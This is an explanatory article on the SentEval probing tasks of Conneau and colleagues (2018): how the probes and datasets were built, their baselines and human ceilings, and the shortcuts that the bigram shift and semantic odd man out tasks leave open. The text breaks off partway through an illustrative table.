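# The SentEval probing tasks (bigram shift, coordination inversion, semantic odd man out) and what they reveal about encoded linguistic structure

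## Sentence vectors, probing classifiers and the first probing tasks, 2016 to 2017

The SentEval probing tasks are ten labelled datasets for testing which linguistic properties of a sentence can be recovered from the vector that a neural network computes for it. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced them in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* and released them with SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating such vectors. In three of the tasks, the label records whether a sentence is intact or altered. Bigram shift swaps two neighbouring words, semantic odd man out replaces a noun or verb, and coordination inversion switches the order of two coordinate clauses. Other tasks test simpler properties, such as sentence length or the tense of the main verb. All ten use probing, a method developed in the few years before.

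### From words to a sentence vector

An encoder is a network that turns a sentence into one or more vectors, which are lists of numbers of a fixed length. It starts from a table that assigns each word a vector. Researchers usually take this table from a system already trained on large amounts of text, which gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. A recurrent encoder then reads the sentence one word at a time, combining each word's vector with the hidden state, a vector carried over from the previous words, to produce a new hidden state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent design with gates, values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state it keeps at each step. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) reads the sentence once in each direction and joins the two states at every word.

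A sentence of twelve words therefore yields twelve vectors. Pooling reduces them to one vector, the sentence embedding. Suppose a two-word sentence gives the vectors (1, 4) and (3, 0). Mean pooling averages them to (2, 2). Max pooling takes the largest number in each position, which gives (3, 4). Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector, (3, 0), and first-token pooling, common in later models, keeps only the first, (1, 4).

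The encoder learns its weights by training on a task with many examples. In translation, the encoder compresses an English sentence, for example, into a vector, and a second network, the decoder, produces the French sentence from that vector. In an autoencoder, the decoder is trained to reproduce the original sentence. In entailment, a classifier receives the vectors of two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. After training, researchers often discard the decoder or classifier and keep the encoder, hoping its vectors will be useful for other tasks.

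Good results on translation or entailment show that the vectors contain something useful, but not what it is. Conneau and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly classifies a sentence from a film review as subjective. It is hard to tell how the system, or even a human reader, reached that answer. Worse, a complicated task may have a simple shortcut. Conneau and colleagues cite Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier's 2014 finding that checking only for explicit negation words gives good accuracy on SICK, a dataset of entailment problems. An encoder whose vectors preserved little beyond the presence of such words could therefore do fairly well on SICK.

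### The probing procedure

Researchers use probing to answer a much simpler question about the same vectors, such as whether they contain the tense of the main verb. The procedure is as follows.

1. Collect sentences and label each one "past" or "present", by hand or with an automatic parser.
2. Freeze the encoder, so that its weights can no longer change.
3. Run every sentence through it and store the resulting sentence embedding.
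4. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the embedding alone. The probe has no access to the words.
5. Measure its accuracy on sentences that played no part in its training, and compare that with baselines.

The encoder is frozen because otherwise it would learn the probing task itself, and the score would describe the retrained network. The baselines matter just as much. On the tense task of Conneau and colleagues, a classifier reaches 89.5 per cent accuracy using embeddings from a BiLSTM with max pooling trained to translate English into French, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simple classifier using weighted word counts reaches 77.7 per cent, even though Conneau and colleagues ensured that no main-verb form occurs in both the training and the test sentences. Using the plain average of the word vectors, with no encoder, gives 89.1 per cent.

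That last figure arises because most sentences with several verbs keep to one tense. In 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the main verb has the majority tense of the whole sentence, so a probe can do very well without any information about which verb is the main one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a study of language and speech models, similarly warns that a probe for grammatical categories may rely mostly on the identity of the word and get the category as a by-product.

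Probes differ in how complex a pattern they can detect. A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts "past" if the total w·h + b is positive. This divides the embedding space with one flat boundary. A multi-layer probe first passes the embedding through a layer of non-linear units, so its boundary can bend. Suppose the first two numbers in an encoder's vectors have the same sign for past-tense sentences and opposite signs for present-tense ones. The vector fully determines the tense, and a small multi-layer probe could easily learn the rule, but a linear probe could not because no flat boundary separates the two groups.

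The choice between linear and multi-layer probes was already a matter of judgement. Conneau and colleagues wanted enough training sentences for multi-layer probes, in case the vectors encoded properties non-linearly. For tense, the choice made little difference on the translation encoder, where a linear probe scores 87.8 per cent and a multi-layer probe 89.5. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, chose a linear probe because they thought a probe should only read information out and leave the computing to the network. They warned that a more complex probe might infer features that the network itself does not use.

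### Decodable, learned, used

"The encoder represents tense" can mean several things, and much of the later dispute over probing comes from sliding between them.

The weakest claim is that tense is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the vector better than chance. This is true of the translation encoder, where the probe scored 89.5 per cent.

Showing that the encoder learned tense in training also requires a comparison with an untrained encoder, which has the same architecture but random weights. In the experiments of Conneau and colleagues, the untrained BiLSTM with max pooling scores 89.2 per cent on tense. Training on translation adds 0.3 points, and training on entailment lowers the score to 86.7, so training accounts for almost none of this encoder's accuracy on tense. With last-token pooling, translation training helps somewhat more, raising the score from 84.9 to 88.1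 per cent, so such results apply to an encoder together with its pooling rule. Much of the tense information seems to come from the pretrained word vectors. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) compares entailment models that started from such vectors with models that started from random ones. For a max-pooled BiLSTM, the tense score was 78.3 per cent with pretrained vectors and 62.9 per cent with random ones.

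The strongest claim is that the model uses tense, meaning that removing or changing tense in the vector would change the model's output in the expected way. If a translation system uses the tense in its sentence vector, then changing "past" to "present" there should produce a French sentence in the present. No level of probe accuracy can establish this. Belinkov (2021) explains why in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. The probe is trained separately from the model, and the model's original task plays no part in the measurement once the vectors have been computed, so the result is only a correlation between vectors and labels. Ravichander and colleagues found that tense could still be decoded from entailment models whose training data contained only past-tense main verbs, even though tense could not have helped with the task.

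A network can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concerns vision networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the vectors at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

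### The forerunners

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Arne Köhn and by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on the fixed vectors of single words. Within a year, others had applied it to whole sentences. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this line of work flourished from 2016 to 2019.

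In 2016, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight investigated what syntax a neural translation system learns when it receives only strings of words, without the grammatical structure built into some older systems. They trained logistic regression, a linear probe, on the hidden states of translation encoders to predict labels that included the tense of the sentence and the sequence of its top constituents, the largest phrases into which it divides (for instance, an adverb, then a noun phrase, then a verb phrase). They concluded that the encoders had learned a good deal of the source language's syntax as a by-product of learning to translate, though they missed some of the finer detail.

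Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested sentence embeddings for length, word content and word order, which are more basic properties than syntax. They used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and a probe with one hidden layer. In the length task, the probe had to assign each sentence embedding to one of eight length ranges. In the word-content task, it received a sentence embedding and the vector of one word, and had to decide whether the word occurred in the sentence. In the word-order task, it received a sentence embedding and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had to decide which word came first. They mainly compared LSTM autoencoders with plain averages of word vectors, each in sizes from 100 to 1,000 dimensions.

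The autoencoders scored 82 to 87 per cent on length at the larger sizes and up to 91 per cent on word order. The averages did surprisingly well, beating the autoencoders on word content at small sizes and reaching 45 to 65 per cent on length, where always guessing the most common range gives about 20. Adi and colleagues found that the length information was in the vector's norm. The more word vectors go into an average, the closer it tends to lie to the overall mean near zero, so longer sentences tend to have smaller norms. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, which fits this account.

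The averages scored 70 per cent on word order, even though an average is the same whatever the order of the words. To find out why, Adi and colleagues removed the sentence embedding and trained the probe on the two word vectors alone. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points, because some words tend to precede others in English and the probe had learned this. Accuracy dropped much more when they removed the autoencoder's embeddings, so those embeddings did encode the word order of the particular sentence. When the researchers randomly shuffled the words in the sentences, the averages fell to chance on word order, while the autoencoder stayed close to its earlier level.

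I think this control is the most instructive part of the study, and it bears directly on bigram shift, which also tests local word order. Nearly all of the 70 per cent score came from something other than word order encoded in the embedding, although such a score on a balanced two-way task would normally be taken as evidence that the embedding encodes order.

The study also showed that an autoencoder's training score can be misleading about what its vectors encode. As the vectors grew from 750 to 1,000 dimensions, the autoencoder kept getting better at reconstructing sentences, but its embeddings scored lower on the word-content task. Adi and colleagues suspected that the larger decoder was good enough at producing plausible English to need less information from the encoder.

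The third strand came from Amsterdam. *Diagnostic Classifiers* (Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, 2016), a workshop paper that Hupkes and colleagues later extended, used probes to test hypotheses about how a network computes its answer. Its sentences were bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), which a recurrent network read one symbol at a time and had to solve. One could do this recursively, by finishing each inner bracket and storing the outer results for later, or cumulatively, by keeping a running total and tracking whether the next number is added or subtracted. After the 3 in this example, the current value is 2 − 3 = −1 under the recursive strategy and 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 under the cumulative one.

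The two strategies predict different numbers at each step, and a linear probe can be trained on the hidden states to recover either series. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probe's output correlated with the cumulative values at 0.95 and with the recursive values at 0.52. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly followed the cumulative strategy. They noted that the fit was poor for expressions whose brackets nest to the right, and that the recovered values changed smoothly where the true running total jumps. Testing two rival hypotheses on the same states gives better evidence than a single high score, but the probe still only shows what can be decoded, so the conclusion about what the network computes went further than the probe could support.

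Conneau and colleagues built on this work but criticised it. Shi and colleagues had used much smaller training sets, which limited them to logistic regression, and it was unclear whether they had controlled for sentence length or lexical overlap. Overlap matters because a probe trained on past-tense examples containing "announced" can correctly classify test sentences with the same word without any general information about tense. Adi and colleagues had tested few kinds of encoder, on sentences that had also been used to train them. Two of their three tasks needed word vectors as additional input, which Conneau and colleagues thought "polluted" the evaluation of the sentence embedding. The 70 per cent for averaged vectors supports this view. Conneau and colleagues also counted the diagnostic classifiers among the methods too closely tied to one architecture for comparing encoders in general.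 They restricted their own suite to tasks that a probe can attempt with only a single sentence embedding as input.

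## How the ten-task suite of 2018 was built

Conneau and colleagues set four criteria for their tasks. Each task had to take a single sentence embedding as input, have a training set large enough for multi-layer probes, and control for nuisance variables. A nuisance variable is anything that lets a probe predict the label without using the property under test, such as sentence length or a telltale word. Together, the tasks had to cover a range of linguistic properties, from which words a sentence contains, through its grammatical structure, to whether it makes sense. Conneau and colleagues thought the set reasonably representative but did not claim it was exhaustive.

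The suite has ten tasks of 120,000 sentences each. That makes 1.2 million labels, far too many to assign by hand, so a program had to assign them. This explains much of what is odd about the suite.

### The sentences

All ten tasks use sentences of 5 to 28 words from the Toronto Book Corpus, a collection of free ebooks from the self-publishing site Smashwords. The corpus nominally has 11,038 books and 74 million sentences, but Bandy and Vincent (2021) found only 7,185 distinct books in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. About 26 per cent of the collection is romance and 14 per cent is fantasy, and a separate vampire category has 600 books.

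Conneau and colleagues used a cleaned portion of this corpus. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues had prepared it for a test in which a system guesses the last word of a passage, described in *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016). They removed duplicates and potentially offensive material, which left 5,325 novels, and released the full text of a random half for training language models. The duplicates that Bandy and Vincent later counted should therefore have had little effect on the probing tasks. The sentences still come from English popular fiction, so a score on the suite describes how an encoder handles that genre.

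The choice of corpus may also complicate tests of later models. SkipThought, one of the encoders in the 2018 study, learns by predicting the next sentence in a book, and Conneau and colleagues kept the probing sentences out of its training data. But later in 2018, Google trained BERT on the Book Corpus, the source of the probing sentences, and OpenAI used the corpus for its GPT models. The training data for these models probably included many of the probing sentences in their original form. This could matter most for the altered-sentence tasks, because the intact sentences may have been in the training data while the altered ones cannot have been.

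Conneau and colleagues ran the sentences through the Stanford Parser when a task needed grammatical information. The parser assigns each word a part of speech, divides the sentence into nested phrases, and identifies grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. Every task has 100,000 sentences for training the probe, 10,000 for choosing its settings (the validation set), and 10,000 for the final test.

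### The probe and the toolkit

The main results of the 2018 study come from a probe with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of the numbers in the embedding, using learned weights, and passes it through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which yields a value between 0 and 1. Conneau and colleagues found that the sigmoid worked better than tanh, a similar curve running from −1 to 1. They used each task's validation set to choose among 50, 100 and 200 hidden units and among dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Dropout sets a random share of the values to zero during training so that the probe does not depend too heavily on any one of them. They also tuned a penalty on large weights.

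Conneau and colleagues repeated the experiments with logistic regression, which has no hidden layer, and found mostly similar results. For the max-pooled BiLSTM trained to translate into French, the hidden layer added more than 3 points only on tree depth, semantic odd man out and coordination inversion, the three tasks they thought required the most nuanced linguistic knowledge. For word content, however, the published scores all come from logistic regression, which did consistently better there, probably because the task has 1,000 classes.

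The tasks became easy to use because they came with a toolkit. Conneau and Kiela (2018) complained in *SentEval* that researchers evaluated sentence embeddings with different preprocessing, classifiers and settings, and that on small datasets these differences could change the outcome. A SentEval user writes a short function that returns the embeddings for a batch of sentences, and the toolkit trains the classifiers and computes the scores. According to its documentation, SentEval covers the ten probing tasks and 17 downstream tasks, which are practical ones such as sentiment classification and entailment.

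Scores from different papers are not fully comparable, even when the papers use the same toolkit. The toolkit's default classifier is logistic regression, which is not the probe used for the main 2018 results. *A State-Vector Framework for Dataset Effects* (2023) uses this default and a tenth of the data. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), the sentence-length task has three classes instead of six.

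It is also unclear whether 100,000 training sentences are the best choice. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) compared seven encoders on six of the suite's tasks and three new ones, using four kinds of classifier and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences. The results at 2,000 and 100,000 agreed least with those at other sizes, while 10,000 sentences with logistic regression gave the most stable ranking of the encoders. This objection to the suite is weaker than it may seem, because the ends of any range have neighbours on one side only, so some loss of agreement is expected there, and the best few settings were close together. Eger and colleagues also warned against mistaking the stable region for a "region of truth". Still, a small difference between two encoders may not hold if the probe changes.

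### Seven tasks on unaltered sentences

Conneau and colleagues call sentence length and word content surface tasks because looking at the words is enough to solve them. For sentence length, the probe assigns the embedding to one of six ranges: 5–8, 9–12, 13–16, 17–20, 21–25 or 26–28 words.

For word content, Conneau and colleagues took the words ranked between about 2,000 and 3,000 by frequency in the corpus and selected sentences that contain exactly one of them. The probe has to identify that word. For example, a sentence about a woman who "wrote something on her cocktail napkin" has the label "wrote". Unlike the probe in Adi and colleagues' version, this one takes only the sentence embedding as input. The target words include "werewolf", "fangs", "dagger" and many first names, which reflects the kind of books the sentences come from.

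The tree depth and top constituents tasks test for syntax. A parser represents a sentence as a tree, with the whole sentence at the root and the words as leaves. Tree depth is the length of the longest path from root to leaf. "The dog that chased the cat that ate the fish slept" has a deeper tree than "The dog, the cat and the horse slept" because it has clauses inside clauses. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so a probe could do well by estimating length. Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences to break this correlation. One of their examples has 22 words and punctuation marks but a depth of only 5, because it mostly lists things side by side.

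The top-constituents task comes from Shi and colleagues. Each of the 19 most common sequences of top constituents is a class, and a twentieth class holds all other sequences. "Slowly he lowered his head toward mine", for example, belongs to the class for adverb phrase, noun phrase and verb phrase. Unlike tree depth, this task requires only the broad outline of the sentence. Some outlines also have typical words, since certain question types must contain a word such as "who" or "how". Conneau and colleagues suspected that averaged word vectors, which reach 68.1 per cent on this task, benefit from such cues.

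In the other three tasks, a probe predicts the tense of the main verb, the number of its subject and the number of its direct object. In "The hobbits waited patiently", the tense is past and the subject is plural. A probe can predict these reliably only if the embedding preserves both the feature and the word it belongs to. No target verb or noun occurs in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

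A classifier whose only input was the number of words tested the control for length. It scored 50.3 per cent on subject number, 50.1 on object number and 18.1 on tree depth, all within half a point of always guessing the most common class. Length helped a little on tense, where the classifier scored 56.5 per cent against 50 for guessing, and on top constituents, where it scored 9.3 against 5.

The table lists all ten tasks. The guessing column gives the reported accuracy of always choosing the most common class. The human ceiling is the accuracy that people reach on a task, or the accuracy found by checking the automatic labels.

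| Task | Group | Classes | Source of label | Guessing (%) | Human ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 6 | Word count | 20.0 | 100 |
| Word content | Surface | 1,000 | Word list | 0.5 | 100 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | 8 | Parser | 17.9 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | 20 | Parser | 5.0 | 84.0 |
| Bigram shift (BShift) | Syntactic | 2 | Alteration | 50.0 | 98.0 |
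| Tense | Semantic | 2 | Parser | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | Semantic | 2 | Parser | 50.0 | 88.0 |
| Object number | Semantic | 2 | Parser | 50.0 | 86.5 |
| Semantic odd man out (SOMO) | Semantic | 2 | Alteration | 50.0 | 81.2 |
| Coordination inversion (CoordInv) | Semantic | 2 | Alteration | 50.0 | 85.0 |

Conneau and colleagues describe all the datasets as balanced, with equally many sentences in each class, but some of the guessing figures do not fit. With equal classes, guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time for length (six classes), 0.1 per cent for word content (1,000 classes) and 12.5 per cent for tree depth (eight classes). The released data for tree depth, at least, are not balanced. Eger and colleagues found the most common depth 2.2 times as frequent as the rarest. A loading script on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, also lists only seven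 depths, from 5 to 11, whereas the 2018 paper has eight, from 5 to 12. Eger and colleagues list length and word content as balanced, so the guessing figures for those two tasks remain unexplained.

Conneau and colleagues acknowledged that the boundary between syntactic and semantic tasks was "somewhat arbitrary". They counted tense and number, which are usually considered grammar, as semantic because their encoders treated each word as an indivisible unit. Such an encoder has no access to the ending "-ed" and has to rely on what the sentence is about, for example whether an event took place in the past. This argument is weaker for later models such as BERT, which split many words into pieces and so may receive the ending separately. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* avoids the problem by classing all three altered-sentence tasks as "higher-order".

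### Labels from a parser and labels from an alteration

The source of a task's labels matters more for interpretation than the task's group. In five of the tasks, the labels come from a parser's analysis of sentences that people wrote, and they may be wrong. If the parser mistakes a noun for the main verb, the tense label is false, and a probe that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

In the three altered-sentence tasks, the label records whether the program altered the sentence. The label is therefore always correct, but an altered sentence may happen to read well, and a reader then could not tell that it had been altered. The parser only helps make the alterations, for example by finding the nouns and verbs that semantic odd man out replaces, and bigram shift does not need it.

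The two kinds of task also differ in what correlates with the label. In an unaltered sentence, a plural subject affects the verb form and often appears with other plural nouns, so the label correlates with many other features. When a program alters a randomly chosen half of the sentences, any systematic difference between the halves must come from the alteration. That difference can still be crude, such as a very rare pair of neighbouring words.

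Altered sentences can cause problems for encoders that depend on a parser. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026), which presents an encoder that uses syntactic structure, reports results on eight of the ten tasks. It omits bigram shift and semantic odd man out on the grounds that half of their sentences are not fluent, which can affect the parsing. It keeps coordination inversion, since swapping two clauses usually leaves each of them grammatical.

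### Redundancy

The main weakness of the tense and number tasks is that their labels correlate with other features of the sentence. The main verb has the majority tense of its sentence 95.2 per cent of the time. The subject has the majority number among the nouns in 75.9 per cent of the subject-number sentences, and the object does in 78.7 per cent of the object-number sentences. A probe that could only tell whether a sentence's nouns are mostly singular or mostly plural would be right about that often.

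Averages of word vectors, which cannot show which noun is the subject, reach 79.8 per cent on object number, almost exactly what the majority rule predicts. On subject number they reach 82.1 per cent, six points more than the rule predicts. English verbs probably explain the difference, because "were" indicates a plural subject and "was" a singular one, and both words affect the average. Using different target nouns in the training and test sets does not remove this clue, because it comes from other words.

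Conneau and colleagues did not consider this a confound. In their view, natural language is redundant, and a good embedding will reflect that. This is reasonable if the question is whether the subject's number can be decoded, but decoding it does not show that the encoder has worked out which noun is the subject. Scoring only the remaining 24.1 per cent of sentences, where the subject's number is not the majority one, would test that better.

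### Human ceilings and copied errors

Conneau and colleagues set the "human ceiling" in three different ways. They assumed 100 per cent for sentence length and word content, because a patient person could always find the answer. One linguistically trained author checked the labels of 200 random test sentences for each of the five parser-labelled tasks. The ceiling for each of these tasks is the share that the parser had labelled correctly, because someone who always answered correctly would match the dataset's labels only that often.

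These ceilings are low, at 84 to 88 per cent, and several encoders exceed them. The clearest case is an encoder trained to turn sentences into parse trees, using trees from the same Stanford Parser that labelled the probing tasks. With max pooling, it scored 95.1 per cent on both subject number (ceiling 88.0) and object number (ceiling 86.5). Conneau and colleagues concluded that it had learned to reproduce the parser's mistakes, and that its high scores on all five parser-labelled tasks were probably an artifact.

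However, an encoder can score above the ceiling without having been trained on parser output. Averaged word vectors, which are trained without a parser, score 89.1 per cent on tense, where the ceiling is 85.0. Sampling error could explain this, because an estimate of 85 per cent from only 200 checked sentences has a margin of error of about 5 points in either direction, so the true ceiling could be close to 90. The probe may also raise the score, because it trains on 100,000 parser labels and can learn the parser's mistakes if they recur in similar sentences. The two results of 95.1 per cent are too far above their ceilings for sampling error to explain them.

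For the altered-sentence tasks, Conneau and colleagues recruited participants in English-speaking countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them which sentences were acceptable and which were anomalous or inverted. They collected at least ten judgments on each of 1,000 random test sentences per task. To filter out careless work, two of the researchers first rated 200 sentences per task without seeing the labels, and the sentences on which they agreed became a control set. The results included only participants who had rated at least ten control sentences with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and their majority vote decided each sentence.

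The filter left an average of 12 judgments per sentence for bigram shift but only 2.9 for coordination inversion and 2.5 for semantic odd man out. The bigram-shift ceiling of 98.0 per cent is therefore well supported. The other two, 85.0 and 81.2 per cent, rest on votes among two or three people, and a larger panel might have scored higher because the majority would outvote individual mistakes. No panel could identify altered sentences that remained acceptable, so the true ceilings are below 100 per cent, but the data do not show by how much.

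Conneau and colleagues intended the suite to compare encoders and find out which properties they encode, not to be a contest to approach these ceilings. In their conference presentation, they stressed that sentence embeddings "need not be good on probing tasks".

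## What the three altered-sentence tasks ask, and the shortcuts they leave

In each altered-sentence task, the probe classifies a sentence as original or altered without seeing the other version. Researchers often treat a high score as evidence of a particular kind of knowledge. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020), for example, uses bigram shift to test sensitivity to word order, semantic odd man out to test sensitivity to incongruous meanings, and coordination inversion to test "broader discourse understanding". This inference is justified only if the probe can't get the same score in an easier way.

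Conneau and colleagues looked for shortcuts by trying several classifiers without an encoder. Their word-count classifier compares how often each word occurs in altered and intact training sentences, then adds up this evidence over the words of a test sentence, ignoring their order. The word-pair classifier does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. They also trained a probe on the plain average of each sentence's pretrained word vectors.

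| Accuracy (%) | Bigram shift | Semantic odd man out | Coordination inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Sentence length only | 50.6 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Word counts | 49.5 | 38.0 | 50.5 |
| Word-pair counts | 63.8 | 39.9 | 55.7 |
| Averaged vectors, linear probe | 50.8 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| Averaged vectors, multi-layer probe | 50.8 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| Human ceiling | 98.0 | 81.2 | 85.0 |

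Random guessing on 10,000 test sentences scores between 49 and 51 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. Several figures in the table lie well outside that range, including two far below it.

### Bigram shift

Bigram shift alters a sentence by swapping two neighbouring words chosen at random. "What are you doing out there?" becomes "What you are doing out there?" Conneau and colleagues showed another example, "We 're married getting", in their conference presentation, and *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (2018) gives "This is my Eve Christmas". According to Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar's *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021), the swaps leave out the beginning of the sentence and punctuation marks. Otherwise a capital letter in mid-sentence or a misplaced full stop would often give the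 swap away. The task needs no annotated data, so Eger and colleagues could easily build it for Turkish, Russian and Georgian.

Averaged word vectors are no help here. If v(w) is the vector of the word w and the sentence has n words, the averages for the two versions are

(v(What) + v(are) + v(you) + v(doing) + …) / n

(v(What) + v(you) + v(are) + v(doing) + …) / n

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so both versions have the same embedding, and no probe can separate them. Their word counts are also the same. A recurrent encoder can give the two versions different embeddings because its hidden state at "are" after "What" differs from its state at "are" after "What you", and this difference can survive averaging the states.

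An encoder could support good performance on this task by representing the rules of English word order, for example that an adjective usually precedes its noun, or that the auxiliary verb precedes the subject in a question. But the frequency of adjacent word pairs is a much simpler cue. Swapping b and c in the sequence a b c d replaces the pairs ab, bc and cd with ac, cb and bd. In "We 're married getting", the new pair "married getting" is so unusual that a classifier with good information about which pairs are common would need nothing else to detect the swap.

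The word-pair classifier's score of 63.8 per cent probably understates how useful this cue can be. The classifier learns only from the 100,000 training sentences, and many of the odd pairs in the test sentences will not have appeared there, so it has no evidence about them. A language model trains on far more text. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on the internal vectors of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models. They used the probes to predict, among other quantities, the log-probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) given the token before it. They found that such statistics can remain highly decodable even after the model's own predictions have moved away from simple pair frequencies.

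Each of these vectors belongs to one position in the text, but pooling could carry the information into a sentence embedding. If one number in a word's vector rises sharply after an improbable pair, max pooling will keep that high value. The probe would then only need to check whether the number is high.

The example in Conneau and colleagues' paper suggests that the likelihood of word pairs alone would not be enough to solve the whole task. The swap in "What you are doing out there?" creates the pairs "What you", "you are" and "are doing", all of them common. Even the runs of three words are ordinary, and the same six words could begin a correct sentence, such as "What you are doing out there is dangerous". The swap is detectable because the sentence ends in a question mark with no further verb, so the encoder has to combine information from both ends of the sentence. It would still not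 need a full grammatical analysis, since a rule that ignores how words group into phrases, and simply treats "what" followed by a pronoun as suspicious in a short question, would catch this example.

Pair likelihood can also mislead the probe about intact sentences. Fiction contains invented names and odd phrasing, so an intact sentence can easily include a word pair that hardly ever occurs elsewhere. The probe has no original to compare it with, so it might well classify the sentence as altered.

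Some sentences labeled "altered" are still grammatical, so a probe working from a perfect grammatical analysis would get them wrong. For example, if the program swaps the third and fourth words of "The man he knew was there", the result is "The man knew he was there", a correct sentence with a different structure and meaning.

Altered sentences that happen to read well must be rare. The human ceiling of 98.0 per cent means about 20 errors on the 1,000 sentences that people judged, about half of which were altered. Even if every error were an altered sentence that read well, these would make up only about 4 per cent of the altered sentences.

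In some altered sentences, therefore, a single odd word pair reveals the change, while in others only the wider context does, and readers cannot tell from the published scores how many there are of each. One could find out by separately scoring the altered sentences in which all three new pairs are common. Without that, a score well above 63.8 is evidence that the embedding preserves information about the order of neighbouring words and how usual that order is. It is not evidence that the encoder represents nested phrases, even though the suite lists the task as syntactic.

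Mohebbi and colleagues examined which word vectors carry the trace of a swap. They used BERT, a network that Google trained mainly to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, and averaged its word vectors into a sentence embedding. The dataset does not record which two words were exchanged, so they made their own swaps in intact test sentences. They calculated how much each word contributed to the probe's confidence in the correct label by multiplying the word's vector by the gradient, which measures how strongly the probe's output responds to small changes in the embedding. The contributions of the two swapped words rose sharply, while the same words did not stand out in the original sentences. Training the probe on only a tenth of the data gave similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the two sets.

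This fits the idea of a local cue but does not prove it. BERT calculates each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "you" in "What you are doing out there?" may be unusual because of the question mark five positions later, even though the trace is at the swapped word. The experiment shows which vectors the probe relies on, but not which parts of the sentence made those vectors unusual.

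### Semantic odd man out

In the semantic odd man out task, the program alters a sentence by replacing a random noun or verb with another of the same part of speech. In one altered sentence, the narrator "wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where "spoonful" replaced "ploy".

A random replacement would often be obvious from the neighbouring words alone. Replacing "ploy" with "water", for instance, would end the sentence with "a water". Conneau and colleagues therefore chose replacements that appear after the previous word, and before the following word, about as often in the corpus as the original word does. In the example, "a spoonful" has to be about as common as "a ploy", and "spoonful" has to come before a full stop about as often as "ploy" does.

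They compared these frequencies on a log scale, which measures ratios instead of differences. Adding 10 occurrences doubles a frequency of 10 but raises a frequency of 1,000 by only 1%. In base-10 logarithms, these steps are 0.30 and 0.004. A fixed limit on the difference in counts would be too loose for rare pairs and too strict for common ones. *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* (2019), which rebuilt most of the suite for multilingual embeddings, kept the matching on both sides and called the task one of the more difficult in the collection.

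Both neighbouring pairs are plausible, so a reader has to use wider context. Conneau and colleagues mention topical coherence and selectional preference, which is the tendency of a word to combine with certain kinds of words (people drink liquids, not arguments). "Real or a spoonful" is odd because a reader expects "real" to be contrasted with something like "fake" or "a ploy".

The matching still leaves some shortcuts. It covers only pairs, so a run of three words can be very unusual even if both pairs in it are common. It also does not control for grammatical relations between words that are not adjacent. Replacing "gave" with "saw" in "She gave him the key" produces "She saw him the key". The pairs "She saw" and "saw him" are common, but "saw" does not take two objects. A probe could classify such a sentence correctly from its grammar, although the task is supposed to test meaning. Finally,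 an encoder might capture only that one word rarely occurs in the same texts as the others, which requires no information about who did what to whom.

Averaged vectors capture little of this. Replacing a word does change the average, unlike swapping two words in bigram shift, but the one unusual word is mixed in with all the others. The linear probe scores 50.3 per cent, which is at chance, and the multi-layer probe scores 54.2 per cent.

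The word-count score of 38.0 per cent is much stranger, because a classifier with no useful information should score about 50. A score this far below chance on a balanced task means that the classifier has learned something related to the labels, since reversing all its answers would give 62.0 per cent. Conneau and colleagues nevertheless took the similarly low word-pair score of 39.9 as confirmation that superficial pair cues do not give away the replaced word.

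The likely explanation is one of the task's own safeguards, though this is an inference and does not come from the 2018 paper. Conneau and colleagues did not repeat any replacement across the training, validation and test sets, so that a probe could not learn a list of inserted words and recognise them in the test. Suppose the program inserts "spoonful" only in training sentences and "onion" only in test sentences. Both words also occur naturally in the novels. The table uses invented counts to show what happens, with a test set one tenth the size of the training set.

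| Sentences containing the word | Training, intact | Training, altered | Test, intact | Test, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spoonful" (inserted only in training) | 100 | 80 + 60 inserted = 140 | 10 | 8 |
| "onion" (inserted only in the test) | 100 | 80 | 10 | 8 + 6 inserted = 14 |

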